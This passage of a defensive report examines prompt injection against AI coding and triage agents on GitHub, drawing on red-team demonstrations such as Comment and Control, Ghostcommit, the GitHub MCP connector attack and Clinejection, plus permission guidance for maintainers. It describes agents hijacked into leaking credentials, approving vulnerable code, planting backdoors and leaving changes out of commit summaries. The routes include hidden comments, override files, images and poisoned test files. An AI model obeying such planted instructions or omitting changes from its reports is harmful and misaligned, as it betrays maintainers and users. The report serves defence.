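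For the library, seven false alarms per million would mean fewer than one false alarm in ten years. A maintainer can easily check each alarm, but should not let the system ban accounts automatically, because an alarm is much more likely to be false than true. The library should also expect more false alarms if it adopts hidden markers of its own. In the census, 101 of the 987 false alarms came from projects instructing their own agents in language that resembled an attack.

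### What the replay tested

In their replay, Nakibly and Babo set up each of the five models as the kind of agent that a given attack targeted. They gave it a short set of instructions and four mock tools, for running a shell command, reading a file, adding labels and posting a comment. They recorded the models' tool calls but did not execute them. They ran every item twice, once as raw source and once with the HTML comments removed.

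GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, complied with eight of the attacks: four of the eight that tried to forge a verdict and four of the 19 that tried to steal secrets. It did none of the side jobs. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra resisted every attack. A forged verdict may be easier to obtain because a triage agent applies labels anyway, so the attacker is asking for a normal action with the wrong value.

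Models that resisted an attack did not always complete the task. Opus returned no answer for 22 of the 43 raw items, and Sonnet for 16. With the comments removed, those counts fell to six and four. An outsider could therefore use hidden text to keep a triage agent from processing an issue, even if the agent never follows the hidden instruction. Haiku and Sonnet often completed the legitimate task and pointed out the injection.

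Those four models may still be vulnerable, even though none of the 43 attacks succeeded against them. Even if the attacks were a random sample of all attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 7%. Because the test used one response per model, it could judge a multi-step attack only by its first step. It also used mock tools and generic instructions, while the targeted projects have their own prompts and programs, which may make an attack easier or harder.

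No model complied once the HTML comments were removed. This result was almost guaranteed, because the census included only attacks hidden in HTML comments, and an action counted as compliance only if the same model did not take it when the comments were missing. The result confirms that stripping comments would have stopped these attacks. It is not evidence about instructions in an issue's visible text, where an attacker who knows about the filter can put them instead.

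GitHub removes HTML comments before its Copilot cloud agent sees an issue. A project that did this for all its agents would also lose every hidden claim, review setting and template restriction. Across the census, a blanket filter would delete 2,238 other notes to stop 43 attacks. Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering by author instead, which keeps the notes that a project's own members and bots wrote.

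### What agents gain from discussion and reviews

Maintainers could go further and keep all outsiders' text from their agents. An agent fixing a bug would then lose the crash report, which it clearly needs, and the discussion below it, whose value is harder to establish.

Two observational studies looked at developers who asked ChatGPT for help with GitHub issues. *Towards Detecting Prompt Knowledge Gaps for Improved LLM-guided Issue Resolution* (2025) identified missing context as the most significant gap in these conversations. *What Characteristics Make ChatGPT Effective for Software Issue Resolution?* (2025) found ChatGPT less effective on issues that involved more collaboration and took longer to resolve. Difficult problems also attract more discussion, so this doesn't show that discussion makes the answers worse. Testing that would require an experiment that gives an agent the same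 issue with and without its thread.

Experiments with coding agents tend to avoid this question by giving the agents cleaned-up task descriptions. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, found many issues in smaller repositories too imprecise for testing, so they had a model write a detailed description from the pull request, any linked issue and the original patch. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, also had a model write the task descriptions. Both sets of agents therefore got a clearer description of the problem than outsiders usually provide.

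*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes a direct test of review comments. A review tool comments on a patch, a coding agent revises the patch using those comments, and tests check whether the revision fixed the problems that human reviewers had found. This measures whether the comments help the next agent, which is better than judging whether they sound sensible. However, the benchmark treats the human reviews as the correct answers, so a tool gets no credit for finding a real problem that people missed. It also assumes that the comments are honest, which is not a safe assumption for the library when an outsider reviews a patch.

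### What agents gain from instruction files

Most evidence on honest AI-directed text concerns instruction files, which are far more common than hidden markers. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, examined 22,854 active GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars and found an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in 26.3% of them. The median project's instructions ran to 818 words. About half of the projects had a rule about verifying work before declaring it finished, but this figure is rough because the models' topic labels for the rules often differed from the human reviewer's.

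The files are popular, but it is unclear whether they help. Gloaguen and colleagues ran four coding agents with and without them on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of real GitHub issues, and 138 new tasks from repositories whose developers had written such files. Developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, a difference that could easily be chance. Model-generated files lowered it slightly, which could also be chance, and increased the cost of a run by at least 20% on average.

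The files changed how the agents worked. When a file mentioned a Python tool called uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, against fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. Agents with the files also ran more tests and read more code. Many files included an overview of the repository, but agents with these files did not reach the relevant code in fewer steps. A file can therefore change an agent's behaviour a good deal without improving its work, and a malicious line could have the same influence.

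Lulla and colleagues found a clearer benefit in speed. They ran OpenAI's Codex on 124 small pull requests from ten repositories, and the median run took 70 seconds with AGENTS.md and 99 without it. Median output tokens fell by 17%. They checked a sample of 50 results for obviously empty or irrelevant changes but did not otherwise test whether the code was correct. Their figures don't directly contradict the higher costs in the other experiment, since output is only part of the cost and the median total number of tokens barely changed.

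*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested the correctness of two agents' work on 17 tasks from three repositories. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while Codex went from 58.8% to 56.9%. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect, since Khatri calculated that it would have detected a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time. His inspection of near misses is more informative because it found that the agents typically failed by implementing something badly, which more information about the repository would not have fixed.

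The best positive result comes from guidance files revised in response to failures. In *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, Shepard and Albrecht (2026) had a model invent small bug-fixing tasks for a repository, attempt them, judge the attempts and amend the guidance to address what went wrong. After three to five rounds, an agent with this guidance resolved 33.0% of the test issues, compared with 28.3% with the original guidance and 25.5% with none.

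The improvement came from producing more patches that the tests could evaluate. About 59% of those patches were correct with or without guidance. The agent used a small open model with a context limited to 16,000 tokens, so a stronger agent that can read much more of the repository may gain less. Guidance tuned for this model also disrupted a different one, so the library should retest its instruction file whenever it changes models.

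In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) tried all 31 combinations of five kinds of instruction and found that including every kind did not reliably produce better code. Their task was unusual because the agents had to rebuild five small Python libraries from the instruction file alone. Zarzycki cites a preprint in which prohibitions helped agents, but random rules helped as much as carefully chosen ones. That should make maintainers cautious about crediting an improvement to the wording of their own rules.

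Outdated instructions can cause harm even without an attacker. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of choices. Adding one sentence to the instructions raised the share of choices that followed the actual code from 4.2% to 91.4%. The paper also cites a study by Yang, He and Zhou in which agents that received no reminder opened a project's separate policy on AI contributions in only 12 of 347 runs. Important rules should therefore be in the file the agent always loads.

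Several of these experiments used older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and newer models may use the files better or need them less. For now, it seems sensible to follow Gloaguen and colleagues, who suggest including only what an agent needs and can't learn from the README, and testing the file before adopting it. For the library, the file might contain the test command, a few unusual conventions and a warning about anything slow.

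A warning of this kind did help in one of the repositories that Khatri used, where the file said that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7, and the average run took 2,066 seconds instead of 2,689. This finding is only suggestive, because it was exploratory and came from five tasks. Even so, it makes the outsider's proposed change to AGENTS.md harder to judge, since a well-meaning maintainer might also tell agents to skip the slow tests. The maintainers can't tell the outsider's motive from the wording, so they need to check which tests the agents would skip and whether those tests would still run before a merge.

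## How text in a repository takes over an agent

An outsider's text can reach the library's agents in four ways. A workflow can paste it into the prompt, an agent can load it as an instruction file, maintainers can merge it into the repository where an agent later finds it, or a tool can fetch it while the agent works on something else. In each case the text crosses a trust boundary, where material from a less trusted party enters a process with more authority. The usual safeguards differ by route, so a project that has blocked one may still be exposed to the others.

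Nearly all of the evidence comes from researchers attacking test repositories. It shows that an attack can work, but usually gives little idea of how often it would succeed.

### Text pasted into the prompt

A simple triage workflow pastes each new issue's title and description into a prompt template. The model should take instructions only from the maintainers' template, but it receives the template and the outsider's words as one text.

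The security company Aikido drew attention to workflows of this kind in December 2025. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes a test of Google's triage workflow for Gemini CLI, run on a private copy of the repository with test credentials. The workflow first put the title and description into environment variables, a standard precaution that stops a shell from running commands hidden in them. This did not protect against prompt injection, because the model still read the text.

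The agent could use only four commands, which let it print text and view, edit or comment on issues. It also held a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could write to issues and pull requests. Aikido's issue reported a broken login button, followed by a passage made to look like part of the project's instruction file. The agent followed the passage and wrote credentials into the issue's description, where anyone could have read them on a public repository. Limiting the agent to these commands didn't prevent the theft because one of them could publish text.

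Google fixed its workflow within four days of Aikido's report. Daelman says at least five Fortune 500 companies had the same problem, but he doesn't name them, and Aikido sells a scanner that looks for it. An outsider's ability to exploit such a workflow depends on who can start it. By default, the Codex and Claude Code actions accept only accounts with write access. Codex users would also have to weaken a separate safety setting for the attack to work. Daelman found that when a Claude Code workflow accepts anyone, an attacker could almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token, even if the workflow didn't paste the attacker's text into the prompt and Claude fetched it with its own tools.

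In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published similar attacks on three vendors' agents, and developed two of the attacks with researchers at Johns Hopkins University. In *Comment and Control*, Guan (2026) named the method after "command and control", the server through which an attacker usually directs hijacked machines. These attacks don't need one because both the instructions and the stolen data travel through GitHub.

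| Agent | Where the attacker wrote | What the attacker obtained | How the vendor responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | An Anthropic API key and a GitHub token, in the agent's review comment | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | A Gemini API key, in a public comment | Added protective wording to the agent's instructions |
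| GitHub Copilot agent | Hidden text in an issue | Four credentials, in a commit | Called the exposure a known limitation of the design |

The attack on Anthropic's review agent works only if the job has access to secrets. GitHub normally withholds secrets from workflows started by a pull request from a fork, but some repositories use a different trigger that supplies them. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) describes how an attacker could then hide the attack by changing the title back to a harmless one, closing the pull request and deleting the agent's comment, so that maintainers see what looks like an abandoned spelling correction.

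The Copilot attack is the most informative of the three because it got past three protections that GitHub had added outside the model. A filter removed credentials from the shell's environment, but the shell could inspect other programs in the same job that still held them. A scanner checked the agent's changes for the usual format of GitHub tokens and missed an encoded copy. A firewall blocked unapproved sites but had to allow GitHub, where the agent delivers its work, so the stolen credentials left in an ordinary commit.

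That attack also required a maintainer, who saw only the issue's harmless visible text, to assign the issue to Copilot. GitHub removes HTML comments before Copilot reads an issue, which should stop this version of the attack but not one that puts the instruction in visible text that a busy maintainer skims past.

An attacker may also want to plant a vulnerability rather than steal credentials. In Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025), an outsider's issue led Copilot to put a backdoor in the pull request it wrote as a fix. None of GitHub's three protections is aimed at this attack, since the agent leaks nothing. If the library's crash report contained such an instruction, the agent might fix the crash and introduce a vulnerability in the same commit.

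The vendors' fixes for the credential thefts were narrow. Anthropic blocked one command, but Guan says another could read the same data. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, he did not try a complete attack after the fix, so the bypass is plausible but not demonstrated. Google added wording but left the Gemini agent with the same tools. Anthropic's documentation, quoted by Lyons, warns that its review action "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. Library maintainers who want an agent to review strangers' work should therefore limit this action to pull requests they trust.

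Lyons reported that none of the three vendors published an advisory or a CVE number when they fixed these problems, so projects pinned to a vulnerable version got no automatic notice.

### Instruction files from an untrusted branch

Malicious instructions are harder for a model to reject in an instruction file than in an issue, because following an instruction file is normally correct. AGENTS.md, for example, often lists directories the agent should ignore, which a bug report has no reason to do. The relevant distinction is between guidance that the project has adopted and a file that merely has the right name and location.

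The attacker has to get the file into the folder where the agent works, but this doesn't always require a merge. If a workflow copies the attacker's branch onto the runner before starting the review agent, the agent may load that branch's instruction files as the project's own.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made an early measurement of such attacks in *"Your AI, My Shell"*. They used a test suite called AIShellJack to try 314 payloads on two coding editors, and the highest success rate they reported was 84%. Vendors have since replaced their models.

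More recent agents still have this weakness. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) describes a workflow in which Codex reviews code and whatever it judges correct is merged. A pull request added a package with a command injection vulnerability, along with an override file that takes precedence over the project's AGENTS.md. The override excluded the new package from review. Codex reported no vulnerability and approved the change. Given the same code without the override, Codex found the flaw and asked for changes.

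The workflow's own prompt was the same in both runs, so maintainers who inspected only that prompt would have seen nothing wrong. An alert on edits to AGENTS.md would also have missed the attack, because the file had a different name. The library's maintainers therefore need to know the name of every file that each of their agents loads.

A bad instruction can also outlast the repository it came from. In another example from *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Gemini CLI saved an instruction to the user's global memory and then loaded it in unrelated, clean projects, so deleting the malicious repository would not remove it.

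A malicious software dependency can also give an agent instructions. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests systems by attacking them, used one to place instructions for Codex in AGENTS.md. According to daily.dev's summary of the test, Codex was to add a five-minute delay to Go programs and leave the change out of its commit messages and pull request summaries. Comments in the code also targeted the agent that writes the summary. Loading AGENTS.md from the default branch at the start of a run may not help if a dependency can rewrite the file during the run.

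OpenAI replied that the risk was not significantly greater than that of an ordinary compromised dependency. This is fair about access, since a malicious dependency that runs code can usually alter the project's files itself. It is less convincing about detection, because here the unwanted change arrives inside a commit that a maintainer requested, under the agent's name, with a summary that omits it.

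These later tests are individual demonstrations, so they can't show whether newer models obey malicious files less often than the editors in the AIShellJack study did. Xu and Wu found that agents tend to follow outdated instruction files. This gives some reason to doubt that the problem has gone away, because a model that reliably obeys honest but wrong guidance has little basis for rejecting malicious guidance that looks similar.

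### Content that passes review and acts later

Maintainers who block unmerged instruction files can still merge a malicious one, so protection then depends on their review. Agents generally treat a file on the default branch as the project's own, although the reviewer may not have read it the way an agent later will.

The ASSET Research Group, an academic security team, demonstrated this with a proof of concept called Ghostcommit. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) covered it on 13 July. The researchers began with a pull request containing a plain instruction to leak the project's secrets. Two AI reviewers, Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit, immediately rated it a serious problem, according to Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents*.

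The researchers then split the instruction between two files. AGENTS.md contained a routine-looking convention about getting a value from an image in the documentation, and the image contained the rest of the instruction. A person reviewing the pull request would probably read the code and skip the image. After the merge, an agent working on an unrelated task followed the convention, opened the image, read the project's secrets and wrote them into the source code in disguised form. Anyone who could read the commit could recover the secrets.

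This attack requires more than the triage attacks because someone has to accept the pull request. If they do, the attacker gains access to an agent that a maintainer runs later, perhaps on a laptop with far more credentials than the review job had. For the library, an obvious choice would be to disguise the attack as a contribution that improves the documentation and adds a diagram.

The results depended on the program running the model. DCOD's *Ghostcommit* (2026) reports that, with Claude Sonnet, the coding tools Cursor and Antigravity carried out the attack, while Claude Code recognised the malicious instruction and refused. Such programs give the model different instructions and tools, and may present an image differently, so a model's resistance in one is not good evidence that it will resist in another.

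DCOD concludes that resistance depends on the surrounding program and not on the model. The comparison shows that the program matters, but it held the model constant, so it can't rule out that the model matters. A different model in Cursor might have refused too. The comparison also doesn't identify which difference between the programs was responsible.

The security company DeepKeep reported a similar problem in July 2026 under the name InkJect. According to IT-Online's *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (2026), a developer in one test asked a model to add a basic information page to a website and pointed it to a public repository containing a doctored image. The model also added a login system with administrator credentials for the attacker. DeepKeep says that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 were susceptible, and that some models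 that refused an instruction in text followed it when it was in an image.

DeepKeep reports that distorting the perspective of text in an image could defeat a scanner that extracts the words before review, while leaving them legible to the model. DeepKeep sells products that address this problem, and IT-Online gives no success rates. Its claims and Ghostcommit still make it unwise to assume that a text-only reviewer has examined everything the fixing agent will read.

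Some delayed attacks leave nothing malicious in the repository. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a setup script that fetches its harmful command when it runs.

### Text that a tool fetches

An agent can also come across the attacker's text while carrying out an honest request. The standard example is the GitHub connector that Willison used to illustrate the three dangerous capabilities. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) disclosed the attack on 26 May.

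*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Willison, 2025) describes a demonstration in which a user with a public and a private repository worked with GitHub through Claude Desktop. The attacker's issue looked like a friendly attempt to win the project's author more recognition. The agent followed the instructions in it and published private material in a public pull request.

The boundary between the two repositories failed. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the connector worked through the user's account and could reach everything the user could. The user's request concerned public material, but nothing limited the agent's access to that material. Invariant's researchers therefore described the problem as architectural rather than a bug in the connector, according to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*.

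Checking who started the agent would not have stopped this attack, because the user was allowed to start it. A list of approved tools would not have stopped it either, because the user had approved every tool involved, as noted in Herkos' *Exfil through an approved tool*, written by the developer of a tool that records agents' actions. A person who read each request before approving it could have noticed that private material was about to be posted on a public page, but the researchers suspected that many users choose "always allow".

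The library's workflow agents are less exposed to this theft because the standard workflow token covers only one repository. A maintainer's desktop agent connected through a personal account could be much more exposed. Both still face the general problem, because even a run that starts from the lead maintainer's own issue can turn up an outsider's report in a search.

### How the maintainer's request changes the risk

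An attack's success can depend heavily on what the victim asks the agent to do, which the attacker doesn't control. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the attacks fixed and varied the user's request. In each of 20 real repositories in Python, JavaScript, C and Java, they planted code that would send a secret to a server they controlled.

In some versions of the attack, the malicious code was in a test or build file, and in others it was in a script elsewhere in the repository that the file called. The attack therefore depends less on persuading the model than on getting the agent to run a bad file without noticing, which could equally happen to a person. It models the period between a malicious change entering a repository and someone finding it.

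Zhu and colleagues tested Codex with GPT-5.4 in 1,920 runs, one for each combination of four tasks, four ways of wording the request, three sets of guidance, 20 repositories and two forms of attack. An attack counted as successful if the secret reached the server. A separate model read the transcripts to judge whether the agent had warned the user or refused.

| Task | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
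|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 41.1–50.0% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 21.2–28.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% | 11.9–18.2% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% | 6.4–11.5% |

An agent running the tests leaked the secret about five times as often as one fixing a bug. (The paper reports 4.5 times, but its percentages give 5.3.) The malicious code was in a test file for both tasks, so the simplest explanation is that an agent fixing a bug runs fewer of the project's tests and often doesn't run the malicious one.

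Comparing test runs with installation is harder, because for installation the malicious code was in a build file instead. Zhu and colleagues argue that agents examine build files but treat test files as tools to use. In the JavaScript library axios, for instance, Codex warned the user about a suspicious installation command, but when asked to run the tests, it read the malicious setup file and carried on. Among runs in which the agent had read the malicious file, it warned the user in 35.7% of installations and only 11.3% of test runs, though the location of the code might account for some of that gap.

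The attack could work even when the agent never opened the poisoned file. The breakdown of these runs, whose totals differ somewhat from those in the table, implies that the secret leaked in about half of such installations. Package managers and build tools run such code automatically, so even a model that detected every malicious line it read would still need protection from code it hadn't read.

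The wording of the request had a much smaller effect. Zhu and colleagues grouped prompts posted on social media into 15 styles and compared three of them with a plain request. The success rate was 24.2% with the plain request, 19.4% with very short, incomplete requests and 26.2% with requests full of typing errors. The increase with typing errors could easily be chance.

Even the result for short requests is weaker than it looks. The researchers picked the three styles that had differed most from the plain request in a trial on part of the same benchmark, which made a difference in the full experiment more likely. The test for an overall effect of wording barely met the usual significance threshold (p = 0.048).

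The paper also explains the result in two incompatible ways. One passage says that the agent explores the project more thoroughly after a vague request and finds the poisoned files. The abstract and a later case study say that it does less work and never reaches them. The case study has better evidence. Its agent made 37 tool calls and ran two test commands after the short request, compared with 52 calls and six test commands after the plain one. If that is typical, writing vague requests gives maintainers a less thorough agent and no real security. The plain requests also led to leaks more often than the short ones, which undermines the paper's proposal to rewrite all requests in a standard, well-specified style.

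The three conditions were no guidance, ordinary productivity instructions, and those instructions plus security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code. The security rules made Codex warn users more often but did not clearly reduce successful attacks, because the warning often came after the code had run. A similar rule in the library's AGENTS.md might help maintainers discover a theft, but they couldn't count on it to prevent one.

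Running tests was also the most dangerous task in smaller comparisons with other agents and models. Attacks succeeded most often against Codex, with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and least often against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. They succeeded less often against OpenCode, another coding agent, than against Codex when both used GPT-5.4. As with Ghostcommit, the same model behaved differently in different programs.

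In all of these runs, the agent could act without approval and reach the attacker's server, so the rates describe an agent with few external limits. For the library, the ranking of the tasks is more useful than the exact percentages. Running the outsider's tests may be the riskiest request of all if the pull request has changed them, though a maintainer might see it as a cautious first step before letting an agent edit anything.

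### What each route requires and which defences it evades

The demonstrations differ most in how much cooperation the attacker needs from the project.

| Route | Boundary that fails | What the attacker needs | What researchers obtained | Defence that it evades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text pasted into the prompt | Between the maintainers' template and the outsider's words | An account, and a workflow that outsiders can start or a maintainer who assigns the issue | API keys, GitHub tokens, a backdoor in a pull request | Protection against shell injection, short command lists, secret scanning |
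| Instruction file | Between adopted guidance and a file with the right name | A branch that the agent loads, or a dependency that can write files | Approval of vulnerable code, unwanted changes to programs | Review of the workflow's prompt, alerts limited to AGENTS.md |
| Content that acts later | Between what a reviewer examined and what an agent later reads or runs | A merge, and a later run that reaches the content | Project secrets | AI review of text, human review that skips images |
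| Text that a tool fetches | Between the material the user asked about and everything the agent can reach | An issue or similar text that the agent is likely to find | Private repository data | Checks on who started the run, lists of approved tools |

Pasted text is the easiest way into the library, because the triage agent has to read issues written by outsiders. Restricting who can start a run works better for the fixing agent than for the triage agent, but a maintainer can still assign the fixing agent a malicious issue or have it search through old issues.

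Stripping HTML comments would not have stopped the attacks that used the pull request title, the override file, the image or the friendly issue in the GitHub connector case, because none of them relied on a hidden comment. A model's own resistance to malicious instructions can help against more of these attacks, but it varies with the program the model runs in, and it does nothing when a build tool runs malicious code that the model never read.

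The stolen data or harmful code left through actions the agents had permission to take, except in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, where the secret went straight to an outside server. The other agents edited an issue, posted a comment, approved a change, pushed a commit or opened a pull request, and for most of them that action was part of the job.

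## Choosing which write actions to allow

An agent's permissions limit how much damage such an attack can do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential does not give its holder authority to do everything the credential permits. The maintainers therefore have to decide for each action whether a given agent needs it.

### Write actions in order of consequence

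The table starts with the mildest action. The last column uses GitHub's names for token permissions.

| Write action | Can maintainers undo it? | What it can set off | Who may suffer | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Yes | Workflows that start on a label, such as a fixing agent | Maintainers who sort by labels | `issues: write`, or `pull-requests: write` on a pull request |
| Comment | They can delete it, but not from people's email | Agents and workflows that respond to comments | Readers, and the owner of any secret in the text | Same as for a label |
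| New branch | Yes, unless someone has copied it | Workflows that run on every push | Owners of secrets in those workflows | `contents: write` |
| Pull request | They can close it but not delete it | Tests and review agents | Reviewers, and agents that read it | `pull-requests: write`, plus `contents: write` for its branch |
| Push to a shared branch | A new commit can reverse it, but existing copies keep it | Tests, builds, deployments | Everyone who builds from the branch | `contents: write` |
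| Edit to a workflow file | They can restore the file, but not reverse what the job did | The altered job, with its token and secrets | Owners of those credentials | Workflows, plus `contents: write` |
| Approval | Only until the merge | An automatic merge | Everyone who relies on the review | `pull-requests: write`, if a repository setting allows it |
| Merge | As for a push | Everything that runs on the default branch | Everyone who builds from it | `contents: write` |
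| Tag (a name for one version) | They can delete it, but existing copies keep it | Release workflows | Projects that install by tag | `contents: write` |
| Release | They can withdraw it, but not from machines that installed it | Automatic updates | All users | `contents: write` on GitHub; a separate credential for a package registry |

This order is approximate. In a project whose workflows hold a release credential, editing a workflow file may be worse than merging bad code, because the edited job can use the credential immediately. A label that starts the fixing agent also deserves more caution than one that only sorts issues.

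The permissions don't follow the same order. On GitHub, five of the ten actions, from creating a branch to publishing a release, need only `contents: write`. *GitHub App permissions details*, a help page from the software vendor Typo, lists commits, branches, releases and merges under this one permission. Maintainers who grant it so an agent can push a patch to a new branch also allow the rest, unless they add rules that protect the default branch and the tags.

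Workflow files are better protected because GitHub requires a separate Workflows permission to edit them. A GitHub App or a personal token can hold this permission, but the standard token of a workflow job cannot. Aviator's *GitHub App permissions* warns that its merge tool may fail on a pull request that changes workflow files if it lacks the permission. For an agent, that failure is useful because it can stop unwanted changes to workflow files.

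A repository setting lets GitHub Actions workflows approve pull requests, and a job with `contents: write` can merge a pull request once the branch's rules allow it. GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, written for its agent workflows, states too broadly that GitHub Actions cannot approve or merge pull requests.

### Which actions start other jobs

The same action can have different effects depending on which token authorizes it. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* gives the example of a job that labels a new issue. Workflows triggered by a label will start if the job uses a personal token, but not if it uses its standard token. Maintainers who switch to a personal token to fix an unrelated permission error may therefore unknowingly allow the triage agent's labels to start the fixing agent.

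Pull requests are a partial exception. When a job uses the standard token to open or update one, GitHub prepares the tests but doesn't run them until someone with write access approves them. If the job uses an App's token or a personal token, the tests run immediately.

Requests to start a workflow directly are a full exception and always work. A job with `actions: write` can start any workflow that has a manual trigger. If the library's release workflow has one, this permission may be enough to publish a release. The permission also lets a job delete saved build files.

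### Clinejection

In February 2026 an outsider published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open source coding agent. The outsider probably got in through a triage agent whose token only allowed it to read the repository and write to issues.

Cline's maintainers had added the agent on 21 December 2025. It ran Claude on every new issue, accepted issues from any GitHub account and had a shell. Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, showed that an issue title could lead from there to the credentials for publishing Cline. The attack crossed five boundaries:

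1. The workflow pasted the outsider's title into the agent's prompt.
2. Following an instruction in the title, the agent installed a package. The installer ran the package's code on the runner, and the model had no chance to inspect it.
3. That code could write to the build cache, where GitHub keeps files so that later jobs need not download them again. Workflows on the default branch share this cache. The triage job had no permission to delete entries, but it could fill the cache past its 10 GB limit. GitHub would then evict the older entries, and the attacker could put altered files in their place.
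4. The job that published a test version each night restored files from the cache. It would run the attacker's code while holding the publishing credentials.
5. Those credentials also worked for ordinary releases. Two of the registries tie a credential to the publisher, and Cline used a single package on the third, npm, for both nightly and ordinary versions of its command-line program.

The third step had become easier on 20 November 2025, when GitHub began removing excess cache entries immediately instead of once every 24 hours. An attacker could then complete the step in a single run.

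Willison (2026) says the two workflows were connected because they used the same cache key, the name under which a job saves files. Khan's broader explanation is that any workflow can write to the cache under any key, even if its file never mentions caching. Giving the triage workflow its own key would therefore not have separated it from the release job.

Khan tested the injection on a copy of the repository, where Claude Opus 4.5, a strong model at the time, followed it in every attempt. The four newer models that resisted every attack in Nakibly and Babo's replay might do better, but the permissions gave Cline no protection if the model failed.

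Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January, tried three more times to reach the company, and published on 9 February. Cline removed the workflows within 30 minutes and started replacing its credentials, but staff deleted the wrong npm token, as Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem*. They checked npm's page of the organisation's tokens, which showed none active because it did not list the exposed one. On 10 February Khan passed on an anonymous claim that credentials for npm and another registry still worked. Cline replied the next day that it had replaced everything.

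At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only changes were a new version number and a script that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on the user's machine. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. StepSecurity, a security company, put the number of downloads at roughly 4,000, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Automated systems also download packages, so the number of affected machines may be lower than the number of downloads.

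The editor extension, for which Cline had claimed 5 million installs, was not affected. Rizwan describes the impact as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate project. That is fair for this package, but an attacker could have used the same token to deliver malicious code.

How the attacker got the token is still uncertain. Khan found signs of cache tampering in nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February, before he published, but could not tell whether the tampering had begun with the triage workflow. In a later statement, quoted by the AI Incident Database, he says that he did no overt testing on Cline's own repository. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concludes that someone else found his test and used the triage workflow to steal the secrets. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method. Cline has confirmed the weakness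 itself, so the design lesson doesn't depend on how the token was stolen.

After the disclosure, Cline told Khan that its production releases required a maintainer's approval, which had reduced its exposure. The requirement could not stop someone who held the token from publishing straight to npm without running Cline's release workflow.

### Least privilege for each job

Least privilege means granting a job only the access its task requires. GitHub's *Assigning permissions to jobs* explains that maintainers can set permissions for each job separately, and that naming any one permission sets most of the others to none. Setting permissions for each job is better than setting them for the whole workflow, which gives every job the access that the most demanding one needs. GitHub also warns that an action can reach the job's token even if the workflow never passes it on, so leaving the token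 out of an agent's settings is not enough to limit the agent's access.

Cline's triage token already had narrow permissions, but the attack went through the shell and the cache, which those permissions did not control. Least privilege therefore has to cover an agent's tools as well. Khan recommends that a triage agent have no shell and no ability to write or edit files. Rizwan compares giving such an agent a shell to giving one to every GitHub user. The comparison seems right for any job that strangers can start.

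Some permissions also allow more than the task needs. An agent that only adds labels needs `issues: write`, which also lets it comment, close issues and edit other people's text. RyotaK's attack on Claude Code Action used this permission to rewrite a trusted user's issue. If GitHub offers no narrower permission, the maintainers can give it to a separate job instead of the model and have that job carry out the one action the model requests.

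### No secrets in jobs that outsiders can start

If a stranger can start a job, the maintainers should assume that a stranger may eventually read everything in it. The job should therefore not contain a publishing credential, regardless of the prompt's instructions for handling it.

Maintainers can give a review agent write access by accident when they choose its trigger. GitHub normally withholds secrets from a fork's pull request, so a review agent running on one lacks the key it needs to call its model. Maintainers may then switch to `pull_request_target`, a trigger that supplies secrets. According to *Permissions for the GITHUB_TOKEN*, a page of GitHub's documentation, that trigger also gives the job a token with read and write access, even when the pull request comes from a public fork. Anyone who uses it should set the token's permissions explicitly and never run the fork's code in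 that job.

The model key is a secret too, and the agent can't work without one. Giving each agent its own key with a spending limit at least limits a thief to some free model use, with no access to the repository.

Cline's triage job did not hold the publishing secrets, so it largely followed this rule, but the attack was still possible. A job that holds secrets also should not load files that a job open to outsiders could have written. Cline has since stopped using caches in every workflow that handles publishing credentials. Its builds may take a few minutes longer, which is acceptable for a release.

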